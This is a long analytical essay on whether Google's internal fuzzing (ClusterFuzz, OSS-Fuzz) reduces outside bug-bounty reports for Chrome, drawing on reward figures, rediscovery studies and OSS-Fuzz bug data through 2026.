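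In August 2012, the Google engineer Chris Evans announced a "significant drop-off" in outside reports in the Chromium Blog post *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012). He took this as a sign that bugs were becoming harder to find. He credited the wider community's efforts and did not mention ClusterFuzz.

Google responded by adding bonuses of $1,000 or more for bugs that were particularly easy to exploit, bugs in code where few people had found any, and serious bugs that also affected many other products. Higher rewards make sense whether reports fell because outsiders had stopped looking or because each bug now took them longer to find.

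The drop-off doesn't appear in the yearly counts. Outsiders sent 26% more reports in 2012 than in 2011. The fall may have been brief, the new bonuses may have reversed it, or Google may have been counting something else, such as reports it had paid for. In 2013, with the bonuses in place, outside reports fell by 14%. Because a decline that seemed significant to Google in August didn't show up in the full-year total, a yearly change as small as the 5% rise in 2015 is weak evidence either way.

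### What else changed

The internal count is a poor measure of how much fuzzing Google did. It combines bugs found by ClusterFuzz with bugs found by employees, and it counts bugs rather than tests run. ClusterFuzz could run twice as many tests as the year before and find fewer bugs because earlier runs had already found the easy ones.

Chrome's code also grew, and more code usually means more bugs. If the code outsiders search grew by more than 67% between 2012 and 2019, they found fewer bugs per line in 2019 than in 2012, even though they found more in total. Bugs per line is arguably the better measure of how hard a browser is to attack, although an attacker needs only one bug anywhere in the code.

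Rewards probably affected the number of outside reports more directly. Outside reports on Chromium rose from 83 in 2009 to 436 in 2010, the year Google launched its first reward programme. Rewards can't account for all of this rise, since internal reports tripled at the same time. In 2019 Google raised its rewards again, along with the bonus for outsiders' fuzzers. Dark Reading's *Google Paid Record $8.7 Million to Bug Hunters in 2021* reports that Google paid $2.1 million for Chrome bugs in 2020, 83% more than in 2019, which puts the 2019 total at about $1.15 million. In 2021 Google paid $3.3 million.

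The number of people searching for bugs must also have changed, but there is no yearly count. Over the fourteen years, Atefi and colleagues counted 1,297 different outsiders who reported bugs in stable releases and 198 who reported bugs in development releases.

Outsiders also had better tools, many of them from Google, including AddressSanitizer, libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz, which are free for anyone to use. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accept a fuzzer's output as part of a basic report. Google's work on fuzzing may therefore have increased outside reports by making outsiders better at finding bugs, while its own fuzzers were reducing the number left to find.

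Outside reports can also raise the internal count. Google told researchers in October 2026 that a main purpose of the Chrome programme had always been to find ways to improve its own testing (Help Net Security, *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay*, 2026). When an outsider reports a bug in a parser that no harness reaches, engineers can write a harness for it, and ClusterFuzz may then find ten more bugs there. Both counts would go up without fuzzing having got worse.

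Researchers would need a version of Chrome that nobody fuzzed to separate these causes. The nearest substitute is the period before ClusterFuzz started, but it covers only two years of the reward programme, when outside reports were growing fast from a small base. Firefox isn't a suitable comparison because Mozilla fuzzes it too.

Engineers wrote harnesses for different parts of Chrome at different times, and Chromium's tracker records which component a bug affects, so outside reports could be compared across components. If reports on a component usually fell after it got its first harness, and reports on similar components without one did not, that would be much better evidence than any yearly total that fuzzing finds bugs outsiders would otherwise have reported. It would still be imperfect, because engineers tend to write harnesses first for the code that worries them most.

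### The seven-day rule

Google's payment rules also affect which bugs outsiders report. Under the Chrome programme's rules, a report on code that is seven days old or less is unlikely to earn a reward, particularly if the bug was found by fuzzing, because Google's own fuzzers have often found such bugs too. Under the programme's FAQ, if an internal fuzzer finds a bug within 48 hours of an outsider's report, Google treats the bug as already known and pays nothing.

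Suppose a developer adds a faulty change on a Monday and an outsider's fuzzer finds the bug on Friday. If she reports it immediately, Google probably won't pay. If she waits until the following Tuesday, the code is old enough to qualify for a reward, but ClusterFuzz has had eight days to find the bug first. She therefore has little reason to keep fuzzing new code. If many outsiders stop for this reason, outside reports will fall even if ClusterFuzz finds no more bugs than before.

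If the payment rule reduced outside reports, the size of the fall would depend on how strictly Google applied the rule. In the yearly counts, the fall would look as if Google's fuzzing had replaced outside reports. In one sense it would have, since Google wrote the rule because its fuzzers and outsiders were finding the same new bugs.

Google introduced the rule in early 2023, so it can't have affected the tracker counts, which end in September 2022. Any effect would appear in the later reward totals.

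### Rewarded reports from 2020 to 2025

Google's yearly reward reviews give a much smaller count of outside reports, which excludes duplicates and reports that Google did not accept. The table's figures come from Dark Reading for 2020, Google (2022) for 2021, Google's *Vulnerability Reward Program* (2023) for 2022, and Google (2025) for 2024. The averages are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Unique, valid reports | Total paid | Average per report |
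|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 300 | $2.1 million | $7,000 |
| 2021 | 333 | $3.3 million | $9,900 |
| 2022 | 470 | $4.0 million | $8,500 |
| 2024 | 337 | $3.4 million | $10,100 |

For 2021, the tracker has 1,665 outside reports and Google's review has 333 rewarded ones, or one for every five. Duplicates account for at most 373 of the difference. The rest must include bugs too minor to earn a reward, bugs that the rules excluded, and reports that did not describe a vulnerability. From 2020 to 2021, outside reports on the tracker rose by 24%, but rewarded reports rose by only 11%.

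The tracker count dropped sharply in 2022, but Google's own count of unique, valid reports, published with its reward figures, rose from 333 to 470. The drop on the tracker is almost certainly due to the early cut-off and the reports that were still private.

The number of rewarded reports fell by 28% between 2022 and 2024, from 470 to 337. This is the only clear decline in the reward figures, and it came after more than a decade of continuous fuzzing. But the two totals may not cover the same products. Of the 470 reports in 2022, 363 were about the browser and the other 107 were probably about ChromeOS, which Google had included in its 2021 total. If the 2024 figure covers only the browser, the comparable fall is from 363 to 337, or 7%.

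Google had also changed the rules by then. The seven-day rule was in force throughout 2024. From January of that year, a report with too little information to act on lost its place in the queue if a better one arrived. Starting with Chrome 128, released in August 2024, Google stopped treating a bug as a security issue if it was protected by MiraclePtr, a Chrome safeguard against use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. Outsiders reported this type of bug more than any other in Atefi and colleagues' data. Any of these changes could have lowered the number of rewarded reports by a few per cent, even if fuzzing had not improved.

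Google paid just over $3.7 million to more than 100 researchers for Chrome bugs in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, but there is no count of reports for that year. At the 2024 average payment per report, the total would cover about 370 reports. The real number could be much lower, because some researchers received $250,000 for demonstrating a complete attack that escaped Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web content from the rest of the computer.

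Google paid a record total across all its programmes for 2025, more than 40% above the year before (Google, 2026). Payments for Chrome grew by only about 9%, so most of the increase came from other products.

### The surge of 2026

Reports rose gradually in early 2026 and then very quickly. By March, Google had received more bug reports on Chrome than in all of 2025. If that count covers January through March, reports were arriving at more than four times the 2025 rate. Google attributed the wider change to language models, which had made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. Its own tools were also finding far more bugs, so internal and outside discoveries again rose together.

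The March figure counts reports received, and Google did not say how many were valid. Sorting them had become a serious burden, usually taking a staff member 5 to 30 minutes per report and sometimes longer. Google now has an automated system that filters out spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a Chrome vulnerability, then tries to reproduce the bug. Google has not published the share of reports that pass these steps, which would show how much of the surge was real.

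On 30 April, Google cut its Chrome rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a new base reward of $500 for memory-safety bugs, with higher payments for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their former size. Under the earlier rules, a basic report of memory corruption could earn up to $7,000 if the affected process was sandboxed and up to $25,000 if it was not.

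Google also ended its special bonuses for some attacks on the process that displays web pages. It said AI had made these demonstrations "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). It asked for short reports with concrete proof that a bug exists, since a language model can write a long, convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist.

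The new programme favours reports that are, in Google's words, "additive to what we are finding internally". When Google pays mainly for bugs its own tools miss, the number of rewarded reports will fall as those tools improve, partly because of the programme's rules. A fall after April 2026 is therefore even harder to interpret than an earlier one.

Google predicted that it would pay more in total rewards in 2026 than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If it pays less per report but more in total, it must be paying for more valid reports, unless a few very large rewards make up the difference. But the prediction covers every Google programme, and the company had just raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, so the prediction is weak evidence about Chrome alone.

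There is better evidence that outsiders were still finding serious bugs in Chrome. The April rules offered up to four bonuses, each worth as much as $250,000, for a complete attack on the browser. Google had paid all four by mid-October, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). Each bonus required a working attack, so a report that only sounded plausible could not have earned one.

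On 13 October, Google partly reversed the cuts. It raised the base reward for memory corruption from $500 to $2,000 and brought back a bonus, now $2,000, for outsiders who contribute new fuzzers, according to Help Net Security. It also introduced rewards of up to $20,000 for serious sandbox escapes that don't depend on memory errors. Reports sent after 30 April and still awaiting a decision qualify for the new amounts. Google therefore had three different reward scales in 2026, and part of any change in outside reports over the year will reflect what it was paying.

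Some programmes have paused submissions, so a drop in the reports they receive doesn't mean that fewer bugs remain in the software. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions after an influx of AI-assisted research. Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward programme, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

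Chrome's release notes avoid part of this problem, because each security entry is a bug that a developer has fixed. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for Chrome 153, gives a total of 230 security fixes. Counting the entries by reporter over a year of releases would give a rough number of confirmed bugs that outsiders found in Stable, without the spam and false alarms in the report queue.

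## Do outsiders find the same bugs as Google's own tools?

Fuzzing reduces outside reports to the extent that it finds bugs outsiders would also have found. The evidence suggests that this overlap is modest in released code and much larger in code only a few days old.

### What each group reports

Atefi and colleagues compared internal and outside bug reports on Chromium by release, bug type, severity, component and programming language. The internal reports include bugs that Google's staff found by hand, so this is only roughly a comparison between fuzzers and people.

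| | Internal reports | Outside reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share affecting stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| Most common type of bug, all releases | Memory buffer error (32.5%) | Use-after-free |
| Most common type of bug, stable releases only | Memory buffer error | Memory buffer error |
| Share of the critical bugs | Smaller | Larger |
| Most affected component | Blink, which turns web code into visible pages | Blink |
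| Most common programming language | C++ | C++ |

The bugs that outsiders and Google's tools find differ most in the releases they affect, mainly because the two groups test different releases. ClusterFuzz always tests the newest code, while most outsiders test the version that people use. Atefi and colleagues found no evidence that Google paid more for bugs in stable releases. Google's more recent rules discourage outsiders from looking for bugs in Canary, because bugs there are often short-lived and developers fix them quickly.

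The difference in bug type is less robust. When the comparison covers only stable releases, memory buffer errors (reads or writes outside a block of memory, like the over-long copy in the NOTE parser) are the most common type in both groups. The researchers also took bug types from public vulnerability records where these existed. A bug fixed before Stable usually has no CVE, so the comparison probably omits many bugs that ClusterFuzz caught early.

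All the differences between the groups were statistically significant. Atefi and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if both groups had the same mix of bugs. The p-values were below 0.001 even within stable releases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But with this many reports, the test also detects small differences. For example, with 10,000 reports in each group, the p-value would also be below 0.001 if memory buffer errors made up 32% of one group and 35% of the other.

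Outsiders' larger share of the critical bugs is more interesting, because a critical bug lets an attacker run code on the computer with the user's privileges during normal browsing. But only 309 of the roughly 17,000 rated reports were critical. Rewards also rise with severity, so outsiders have a reason to concentrate on severe bugs and to prove how serious they are.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind couldn't show whether outsiders and Google's tools find the same bugs, because both could report mostly memory errors in Blink without ever reporting the same one. To measure overlap, researchers have to track individual bugs.

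### Bugs found twice

Atefi and colleagues counted rediscoveries, which are independent reports of a vulnerability that someone else has already reported. In Chromium, 8.63% of vulnerabilities in stable releases were rediscovered at least once, compared with 4.26% in development releases.

The rediscovery rate was only twice as high for bugs in stable releases as for bugs in development releases, even though people had many more chances to find the stable ones. About 6.5 times as many outsiders reported bugs in stable releases, and developers took about 6.5 times as long to fix those bugs. Atefi and colleagues therefore concluded that bugs in development releases are easier to find, and that developers fix many of the easy ones before release.

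One weakness of this argument is that the number of outsiders doesn't include ClusterFuzz, which searches development code on thousands of machines. If ClusterFuzz made many of the second reports of bugs in development code, those bugs may be no easier for a person to find.

The researchers also estimated rediscovery week by week, counting only bugs that were still open. In Chromium, the probability that someone rediscovers an open bug in week w after the first report is roughly

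0.02 × w^(−0.60) in stable releases, and

0.02 × w^(−0.41) in development releases.

Adding up the first twelve weeks gives about 10 rediscoveries per 100 bugs in stable releases and 13 per 100 in development releases. This supports the researchers' conclusion only weakly, because they rounded the 0.02 to one digit and the rounding alone could explain the difference.

A low rediscovery rate doesn't prove that Google and outsiders look for different bugs, because the rate also falls when there are more bugs to find. Suppose a browser has 1,000 bugs, and Google finds 300 of them at random while outsiders find 200, also at random. About 60 bugs will be on both lists, which is 14% of the 440 found in total. If the browser has 10,000 bugs and each group finds as many as before, only about six will be on both lists, or 1% of the total found.

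Outside reports depend as much on the size of the bug pool as on whether outsiders and Google's tools share it. Google's search removes 30% of the bugs available to outsiders in the smaller pool and 3% in the larger one. A large shared pool would therefore produce much the same outside reports as two separate pools until Google's tools had removed a large share of its bugs.

Fixing bugs before release also hides overlap. If ClusterFuzz finds a bug and a developer fixes it first, an outsider who would have found it in Stable can't, and the tracker shows no duplicate. So the rediscovery rate will be lowest where fuzzing catches, before release, the largest share of the bugs outsiders would have found.

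The weekly estimates give a rough idea of how much overlap is hidden. If developers had left the development bugs open, there would have been about 13 rediscoveries per 100 bugs in twelve weeks. Extending the curve to a year gives about 33 per 100, but this goes well beyond the period the researchers plotted and counts some bugs more than once.

In 2019, 1,066 reports were about bugs that affected only development releases. If outsiders would otherwise have reported 13% to 33% of these bugs, they would have sent about 140 to 350 more reports, or 11% to 28% more than the 1,241 they did send. This estimate is very rough. It treats all rediscoveries as coming from outsiders, which makes it too high, and ignores the larger number of outsiders who would have searched the code once it reached Stable, which makes it too low. Still, an effect of this size would be easy to miss in yearly counts that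 rose by 67% between 2012 and 2019.

### The dispute over duplicates

All these estimates depend on how well the tracker records duplicates, and researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from its records before. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used duplicate reports on Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL to estimate how often someone else finds a vulnerability that a government is keeping secret. Their original estimate was 15% to 20% within a year for the two browsers and Android, compared with about 6% in an earlier RAND Corporation study (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*).

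The original paper counted 468 of 3,397 Chrome vulnerabilities, or 14%, as rediscovered. A critic went through the 468 and concluded that most were not true rediscoveries. ClusterFuzz had often filed several reports of the same bug, and the researchers had counted these as independent discoveries. The critic thought that only the 45 or so with a CVE number were genuine, which would make the rate 1.3%.

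That figure is probably too low. The critic required a CVE number for the rediscovered bugs but not for the 3,397, which included bugs in development releases that would not normally get one.

Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the mistake the same month in *What You See Is What You Get*. Their first recount gave a rate of 6% to 9% for Chrome. They also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency from the original paper's abstract, which had suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the previously unknown vulnerabilities detected in attacks each year. They now described this as a thought experiment at best.

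For the revised paper, published in October, Herr and colleagues checked the duplicates by hand, limited the data to high-severity and critical bugs in stable releases, and counted a bug as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. They found 195 rediscovered vulnerabilities out of 1,798, or 10.8%. That is fairly close to the 8.63% from Atefi and colleagues, given that theirs covers bugs of every severity and five more years.

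The dispute was partly about what should count as a rediscovery. Herr and colleagues excluded cases where ClusterFuzz found the same bug twice, but they counted matches between ClusterFuzz and an outsider because fuzzing is one of the ways Google finds vulnerabilities. Those matches are the relevant ones for judging whether fuzzing replaces outside reports.

The 195 also include matches between two outsiders, which aren't evidence of overlap with Google, and the paper doesn't give separate totals. In one of its examples, Google found a bug in Chrome's speech-recognition code in January 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, reported it 19 days later. In another, an outside researcher and a Microsoft employee reported the same bug 11 days apart.

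At most 10.8% of these serious bugs therefore had a recorded match between Google and an outsider, but the tracker doesn't record every match. In March 2012, two outsiders reported the same bug a week apart, and a member of Chrome's security team noted in the comments that Google had also found it. Without the second outsider, Herr and colleagues would have missed this bug, because nobody had filed Google's discovery as a duplicate.

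### How soon the second report arrives

Rediscoveries usually come soon after the first report. Atefi and colleagues estimate that a bug that is still open has about a 1% chance of being rediscovered on the first day after it is reported, 0.26% on the seventh and 0.09% on the thirtieth. In the data from Herr and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 195 Chrome rediscoveries made within a year came in the first month, and only 10 came after more than six months.

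Atefi and colleagues took this as a sign that only a limited number of bugs are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Repeated rediscoveries support this view. If all bugs were equally easy to find and people reported them independently, a rediscovery rate of 10.8% would mean that about 6% of rediscovered bugs had two or more duplicates, but Herr and colleagues found that about 20% did. Some bugs must have been much easier to find than others, or stayed open much longer.

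People may also be searching the same code at the same time. A change to Chrome's code gives everyone the same new bugs to find, and a new public fuzzer may lead several people to the same old bug. Atefi and colleagues also considered whether outsiders were saving up bugs from development releases and reporting them once the bugs reached Stable, but this would make sense only if Stable bugs earned larger rewards.

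Permission issues were the type of bug that people rediscovered most often in Chromium, and the browser's user interface was the component with the highest rediscovery rate. A permission error usually breaks no memory rule, so a sanitizer won't detect it. At least one of the two finders was therefore probably a person who understood what the browser should have allowed, rather than a fuzzer. However, permission issues took 103 days to fix on average, compared with 50 for memory buffer errors and 30 for use-after-free bugs. People had more time to rediscover them, which must explain some of the difference in rediscovery rates.

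### Where the overlap is largest

Google's seven-day rule is the clearest evidence that outsiders and fuzzers find the same bugs in new code. Mozilla now has a similar rule, which reserves seven days for its own automated methods. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reports a recent rise in duplicate security reports and cases in which researchers raced its internal tools to a bug. Mozilla wants outsiders to do original research instead of repeating what open-source tools or its internal processes already find.

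Neither company has published how many such matches occur, and both save money by refusing to pay for them. But the rules would make little sense if outsiders and internal tools rarely found the same new bugs. Mozilla's experience also suggests that overlap rates measured before 2023 may be too low for 2026, since overlap should grow as outsiders and vendors use more similar tools.

In released code, outsiders seem mainly to complement Google's fuzzing. They find more of the critical bugs, and about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities known in stable releases have only one recorded finder. In October 2026, Google also raised its base reward for memory-safety bugs, the kind its fuzzers are best at finding, which suggests it thinks outsiders can still find bugs worth paying for.

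The argument that outsiders and Google's own tools find different bugs is weaker for bugs that fuzzers catch before release. Outsiders would probably have found some of those bugs later, and the tracker can't show how many.

### The bugs that attackers used

Attackers are a third group searching the same code. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited Chromium vulnerabilities, which give some idea of what attackers find. The researchers started with the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, then searched the tracker's comments for phrases such as "exploited in the wild".

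The 37, all in stable releases, were more often of high severity than outside reports were (71% against 45%). Memory buffer errors were the most common type and Blink was the most affected component, as in the internal reports. The mix of bug types did not differ significantly from that of all other vulnerabilities (p = 0.87), but with so few cases the test could have detected only a large difference.

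More recent cases are similar. Google fixed eight Chrome vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting in 2025, and another eight in 2026 by 9 November, according to International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). The article describes five of the 2026 bugs. Two were out-of-bounds errors in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and two were use-after-free bugs, one in graphics code and one in code that reads XML files. AddressSanitizer can detect both kinds of error, but only if a fuzzer's input triggers them. The fifth involved code that kept using its place in a list after the list had changed, which often leads to the same kinds of error.

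An anonymous outside researcher reported the XML bug to Google on 6 November, three days before the fix (Gerke, 2026, *Eile geboten*). Google has not explained whether the researcher found the bug by studying Chrome or by noticing an attack. If the researcher noticed an attack, then attackers found the bug before both the fuzzers and the outsiders who report bugs to Google.

The number of exploited bugs did not fall in 2026, even though Google was fixing far more vulnerabilities. Google says Chrome 149 and 150 together contained more security fixes than the previous 23 versions combined. Attackers still exploited unfixed bugs after those releases. *Google's Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reported the year's sixth case on 4 September, and *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported the next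 on 9 September. The XML bug followed in November.

If attackers drew their bugs at random from a small set, and Google had already found and fixed most of that set, such attacks should have become rarer. They may still become rarer, since three cases in a little over three months are too few to establish a rate. The count also includes only detected attacks, so better detection could hide a real decline.

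## What has OSS-Fuzz found in open-source projects, and how early?

By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 open-source projects, according to Google. ClusterFuzz files every OSS-Fuzz report, so these records, unlike Chromium's internal reports, show what fuzzing alone achieved. The table compares the 2025 totals with Google's totals for February and August 2023.

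| Date | Vulnerabilities | Bugs | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 8,900 | 28,000 | 850 |
| August 2023 | 10,000 | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| May 2025 | 13,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Google doesn't say whether its bug counts include vulnerabilities, but they almost certainly don't. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, collected the reports that were public by March 2022 and found 30,947 with a recorded fix. Google's figure from eleven months later, 28,000 bugs, is too low to be the total. If the two columns don't overlap, the total for May 2025 is about 63,000, and 21% of those are vulnerabilities, the same share of bugs that Keller and colleagues found OSS-Fuzz had labelled as security-related.

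*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) counted 56,173 fixed bug reports from 1,125 projects by January 2025, an average of about 50 per project. Some projects have had many more, such as the video library FFmpeg, for which *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) gives over 400. That paper probably covers only vulnerabilities, because its overall total of 12,000 bugs is far below the other counts.

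### Mostly crashes and hangs

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) gives the most detailed breakdown by bug type. It covers 23,907 reports from 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020.

| Main effect of the bug | Examples | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops or hangs | Timeout, running out of memory | 52% |
| The program's logic goes wrong | Integer overflow, division by zero | 23% |
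| The program may reveal private data from memory | Over-long read, use of uninitialised memory | 14% |
| An attacker may be able to alter memory | Over-long write | 2% |

The remaining 9% were of less common types. The bug in the NOTE parser, an over-long read, belongs in the third row. Bugs in the first row are usually less serious, but they can still matter for security, since an attacker who can make a server hang can make it unavailable to everyone else.

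Developers had not fixed 22% of the bugs when Ding and Le Goues collected the reports. Many of the unfixed bugs were flaky, meaning that the same input doesn't reliably reproduce the failure. At least 13% of all the bugs were flaky, and developers had left 86% of those unfixed, compared with 12% of the rest. Some flaky reports may not describe a fault in the software, because a program can time out when the machine running it is busy.

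Unfixed bugs are a particular problem because OSS-Fuzz makes their reports public after 90 days, including an input that triggers each bug. The unfixed bugs in the study had been open for a median of 437 days, so an attacker could have had most of a year to study a typical one.

Some bugs also delay the discovery of others. If a parser crashes on almost every input, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind the crash. ClusterFuzz calls such a bug a fuzz blocker, and it gave this label to 11% of the bugs it checked. It found fuzz blockers in a median of 0.6 days, compared with 3.3 days for other bugs. But developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs, and the code behind them got little testing for most of that time.

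### Five days or 324 days?

Two studies of the same tracker differ widely on how early OSS-Fuzz finds bugs. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days between a bug's introduction and its detection. Keller and colleagues found that the median bug was 324 days old when developers fixed it. Slow repairs don't explain the gap, since the median fix in their data came 2 days after detection.

The main reason is that the studies dated the introduction of a bug differently. Ding and Le Goues used the date that ClusterFuzz gets by searching older builds. Keller and colleagues looked for the change that had fixed each bug, then used the project's version history to find out who had last edited the faulty lines and when.

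Suppose a developer wrote the NOTE parser in 2015 without a length check, but another part of the program rejected any file with a wrong length byte. In 2019 somebody removes that other check, and OSS-Fuzz reports a crash five days later. The same input doesn't crash older builds, so ClusterFuzz dates the bug to 2019, which gives a detection time of five days. The fix adds a length check to the parser, so the method of Keller and colleagues dates the bug to 2015, which gives a detection time of four years.

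In this example, the five-day figure is the right one for users. But ClusterFuzz can also date a bug too late. If a project had no harness for its parser until 2020, ClusterFuzz can't run the crashing input on earlier builds, so it can't trace the bug back five years, even though users have been exposed to it all that time. In that case the longer estimate is better.

The 5 days measure how soon OSS-Fuzz detects that something has changed, and the 324 days measure the age of the faulty code. The typical user is probably exposed for a period somewhere between the two. Neither study separates bugs exposed by a code change from those revealed by a new harness or a lucky input.

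Each figure also covers only a subset of the bugs. Ding and Le Goues could use only the bugs that ClusterFuzz had dated. Keller and colleagues started with 44,102 reports, but many only described failed builds or had no usable link to the source code, so they could trace only 8,048 bugs (18%) from introduction to fix. Bugs with complete records may differ from the others. For example, teams careful enough to mention the OSS-Fuzz report in their fixes may also repair bugs faster.

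Detection time also varied widely by bug type. Timeouts took a median of 32 days to detect and flaky bugs 34, while memory leaks took less than 2. Ding and Le Goues suggest that coverage feedback does little to help fuzzers find timeouts. An input that makes a loop run a million times executes the same lines as one that makes it run twice, so the fuzzer often discards it.

### The backlog and the steady flow

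A project usually has years of old bugs when it joins OSS-Fuzz, and its developers keep adding new ones, so its bug total includes both. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) found that 77% of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz reports concerned regressions. A new project typically received two or three reports a day at first, and later three or four a week. The probability that a report concerned a regression rose from 20% for the first bug to 92% after a few hundred.

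Multiplying these figures gives a rough picture of what changed.

| | Reports per week | Share that are regressions | Regressions per week | Other bugs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 14–21 | 20% | 3–4 | 11–17 |
| After a few hundred reports | 3–4 | 92% | 3–4 | About 0.3 |

On these figures, OSS-Fuzz found about as many regressions per week at the end as at the beginning, and almost all of the decline was in old bugs. One would expect this if fuzzing cleared most of the backlog it could reach while developers kept introducing bugs at the same rate.

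The calculation is approximate. The 20% applies to a project's first bug, so the average for the early weeks must have been higher. The average project never receives a few hundred reports, so the bottom row describes unusually large or active projects.

Keller and colleagues reached a similar result with different data. OSS-Fuzz's finds declined over time in 532 of 562 projects (94.6%). But when the researchers removed bugs older than a project's first OSS-Fuzz report, finds declined in only 278 of 536 projects (51.9%), about as many as would decline by chance. This second analysis offers no support for the idea that years of fuzzing lead developers to make fewer mistakes, though if it used only the 4,301 newer bugs the researchers had traced, it had about eight per project, too few for a reliable trend.

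The two studies give different estimates of the backlog. Keller and colleagues found that 47% of the bugs they could trace were older than the project's first report, while Zhu and Böhme found that at most 23% of theirs were not regressions. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Zhu and Böhme counted a bug as a regression if they could identify the change that introduced it, which can include a change that exposed an older mistake. Keller and colleagues also had later data from more projects, and each new project adds its own backlog.

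Shirai and colleagues followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, roughly one per project per day. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of projects during their first session and 20% during their second. The rate was below 5% by the 26th session, and its median after that was 2.19%.

At a rate of about 2% per session, a typical project would have about seven more sessions that find bugs over the rest of the first year (340 × 0.0219). The first 25 sessions would include between two and five, assuming the rate stayed between 5% and 20% after the second session. A team that stopped fuzzing after a month would therefore miss most of the sessions that find bugs, but it might not miss most of the bugs, because one early session can find dozens.

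These later finds come unevenly. In the projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues saw long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts. Changes to harnesses explain some of the bursts. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2025) compared the seven days before and after 6,411 harness updates in C and C++ projects. The number of bugs found per changed line of code rose significantly after the updates, and the rise was steepest in the first few days. Coverage hardly changed on average, so the new harnesses seem to have tested the code differently rather than tested more of it.

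Coverage does matter from one session to the next, though. Shirai and colleagues compared sessions that found a bug with sessions that did not.

| Coverage compared with the previous measurement | Sessions with a find | Sessions without a find |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Lower | 27.9% | 18.4% |

By these shares, fuzzers were about seven times as likely to find a bug when coverage rose as when it stayed the same, and about four and a half times as likely when it fell. Coverage often falls because developers have just added a lot of code that the existing inputs don't reach, and new bugs are most likely to be in that code. Both results therefore fit the explanation that fuzzers find bugs mainly when the code changes or when they reach code they have not run before.

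It is less clear that coverage keeps rising as fuzzing continues. The median coverage across all projects rose with the number of sessions (a correlation of 0.96), and Shirai and colleagues conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage. But when they calculated the correlation separately for each project, the median was 0.006, so the typical project showed no trend. Only projects that joined early have thousands of sessions, and the overall rise may be partly due to those projects having better coverage to begin with.

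### Before whose release?

Open-source projects have no equivalent of Chrome's Stable channel. Some users download numbered releases, some build the newest source every night, and others have products containing code they copied years ago and have not updated since.

Suppose a library has a release every eight weeks. OSS-Fuzz detects a regression after 5 days, and ClusterFuzz confirms a fix 5.3 days later, using the medians from Ding and Le Goues. The bug is then in the newest source for about ten days. If it arrived at a random point in the cycle, the chance of a release during those ten days would be 10 in 56, or 18%. About four in five such bugs would therefore never reach people who use only the numbered releases, but all of them would reach anyone who builds the newest source every night.

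Timeouts take a median of 32 days to detect and another 10 to fix, so the same calculation gives 75% for them. The same fuzzers on the same project would therefore stop most ordinary regressions before a release but let most timeouts through, while a project with weekly releases would ship both kinds.

Failed builds delay detection further, because OSS-Fuzz can't test a new version it can't compile. In the 342 projects that Görz and colleagues studied, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. A regression introduced during such a gap has more time to reach a release.

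Developers can only shorten the remaining exposure to a bug from the backlog, so it matters when OSS-Fuzz publishes the report. During the years these studies cover, it did so 30 days after the fix, or 90 days after filing if that was sooner. If a project releases every eight weeks, the next release is more than 30 days away nearly half the time (26 days in 56). In those cases, unless the maintainers release early, the report and its crashing input become public while everyone on the latest release still has the bug.

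Users who depend on an old copy may wait much longer. Those who rely on CVEs to decide when to update will hear about few of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds. Ding and Le Goues found CVE records for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs. Their search could have missed some, and regressions fixed before a release don't normally get a CVE. But thousands of the bugs were security problems, many of them from the backlog, so maintainers must have fixed a large number of released vulnerabilities without announcing them.

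### Who found the rest in curl?

Most projects request so few CVEs that their public records contain little information about who finds their vulnerabilities. The developers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, however, publish every known vulnerability with a number, the affected versions and the finder's name. curl joined OSS-Fuzz in 2017.

Five years later, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *5 years on OSS-Fuzz* that the number of CVEs found by OSS-Fuzz had "seemingly stopped at 6". Reports had become rare, and those that still came were about unreleased code. Since 2020, curl has also briefly fuzzed each proposed change before accepting it, which catches the most obvious mistakes even earlier.

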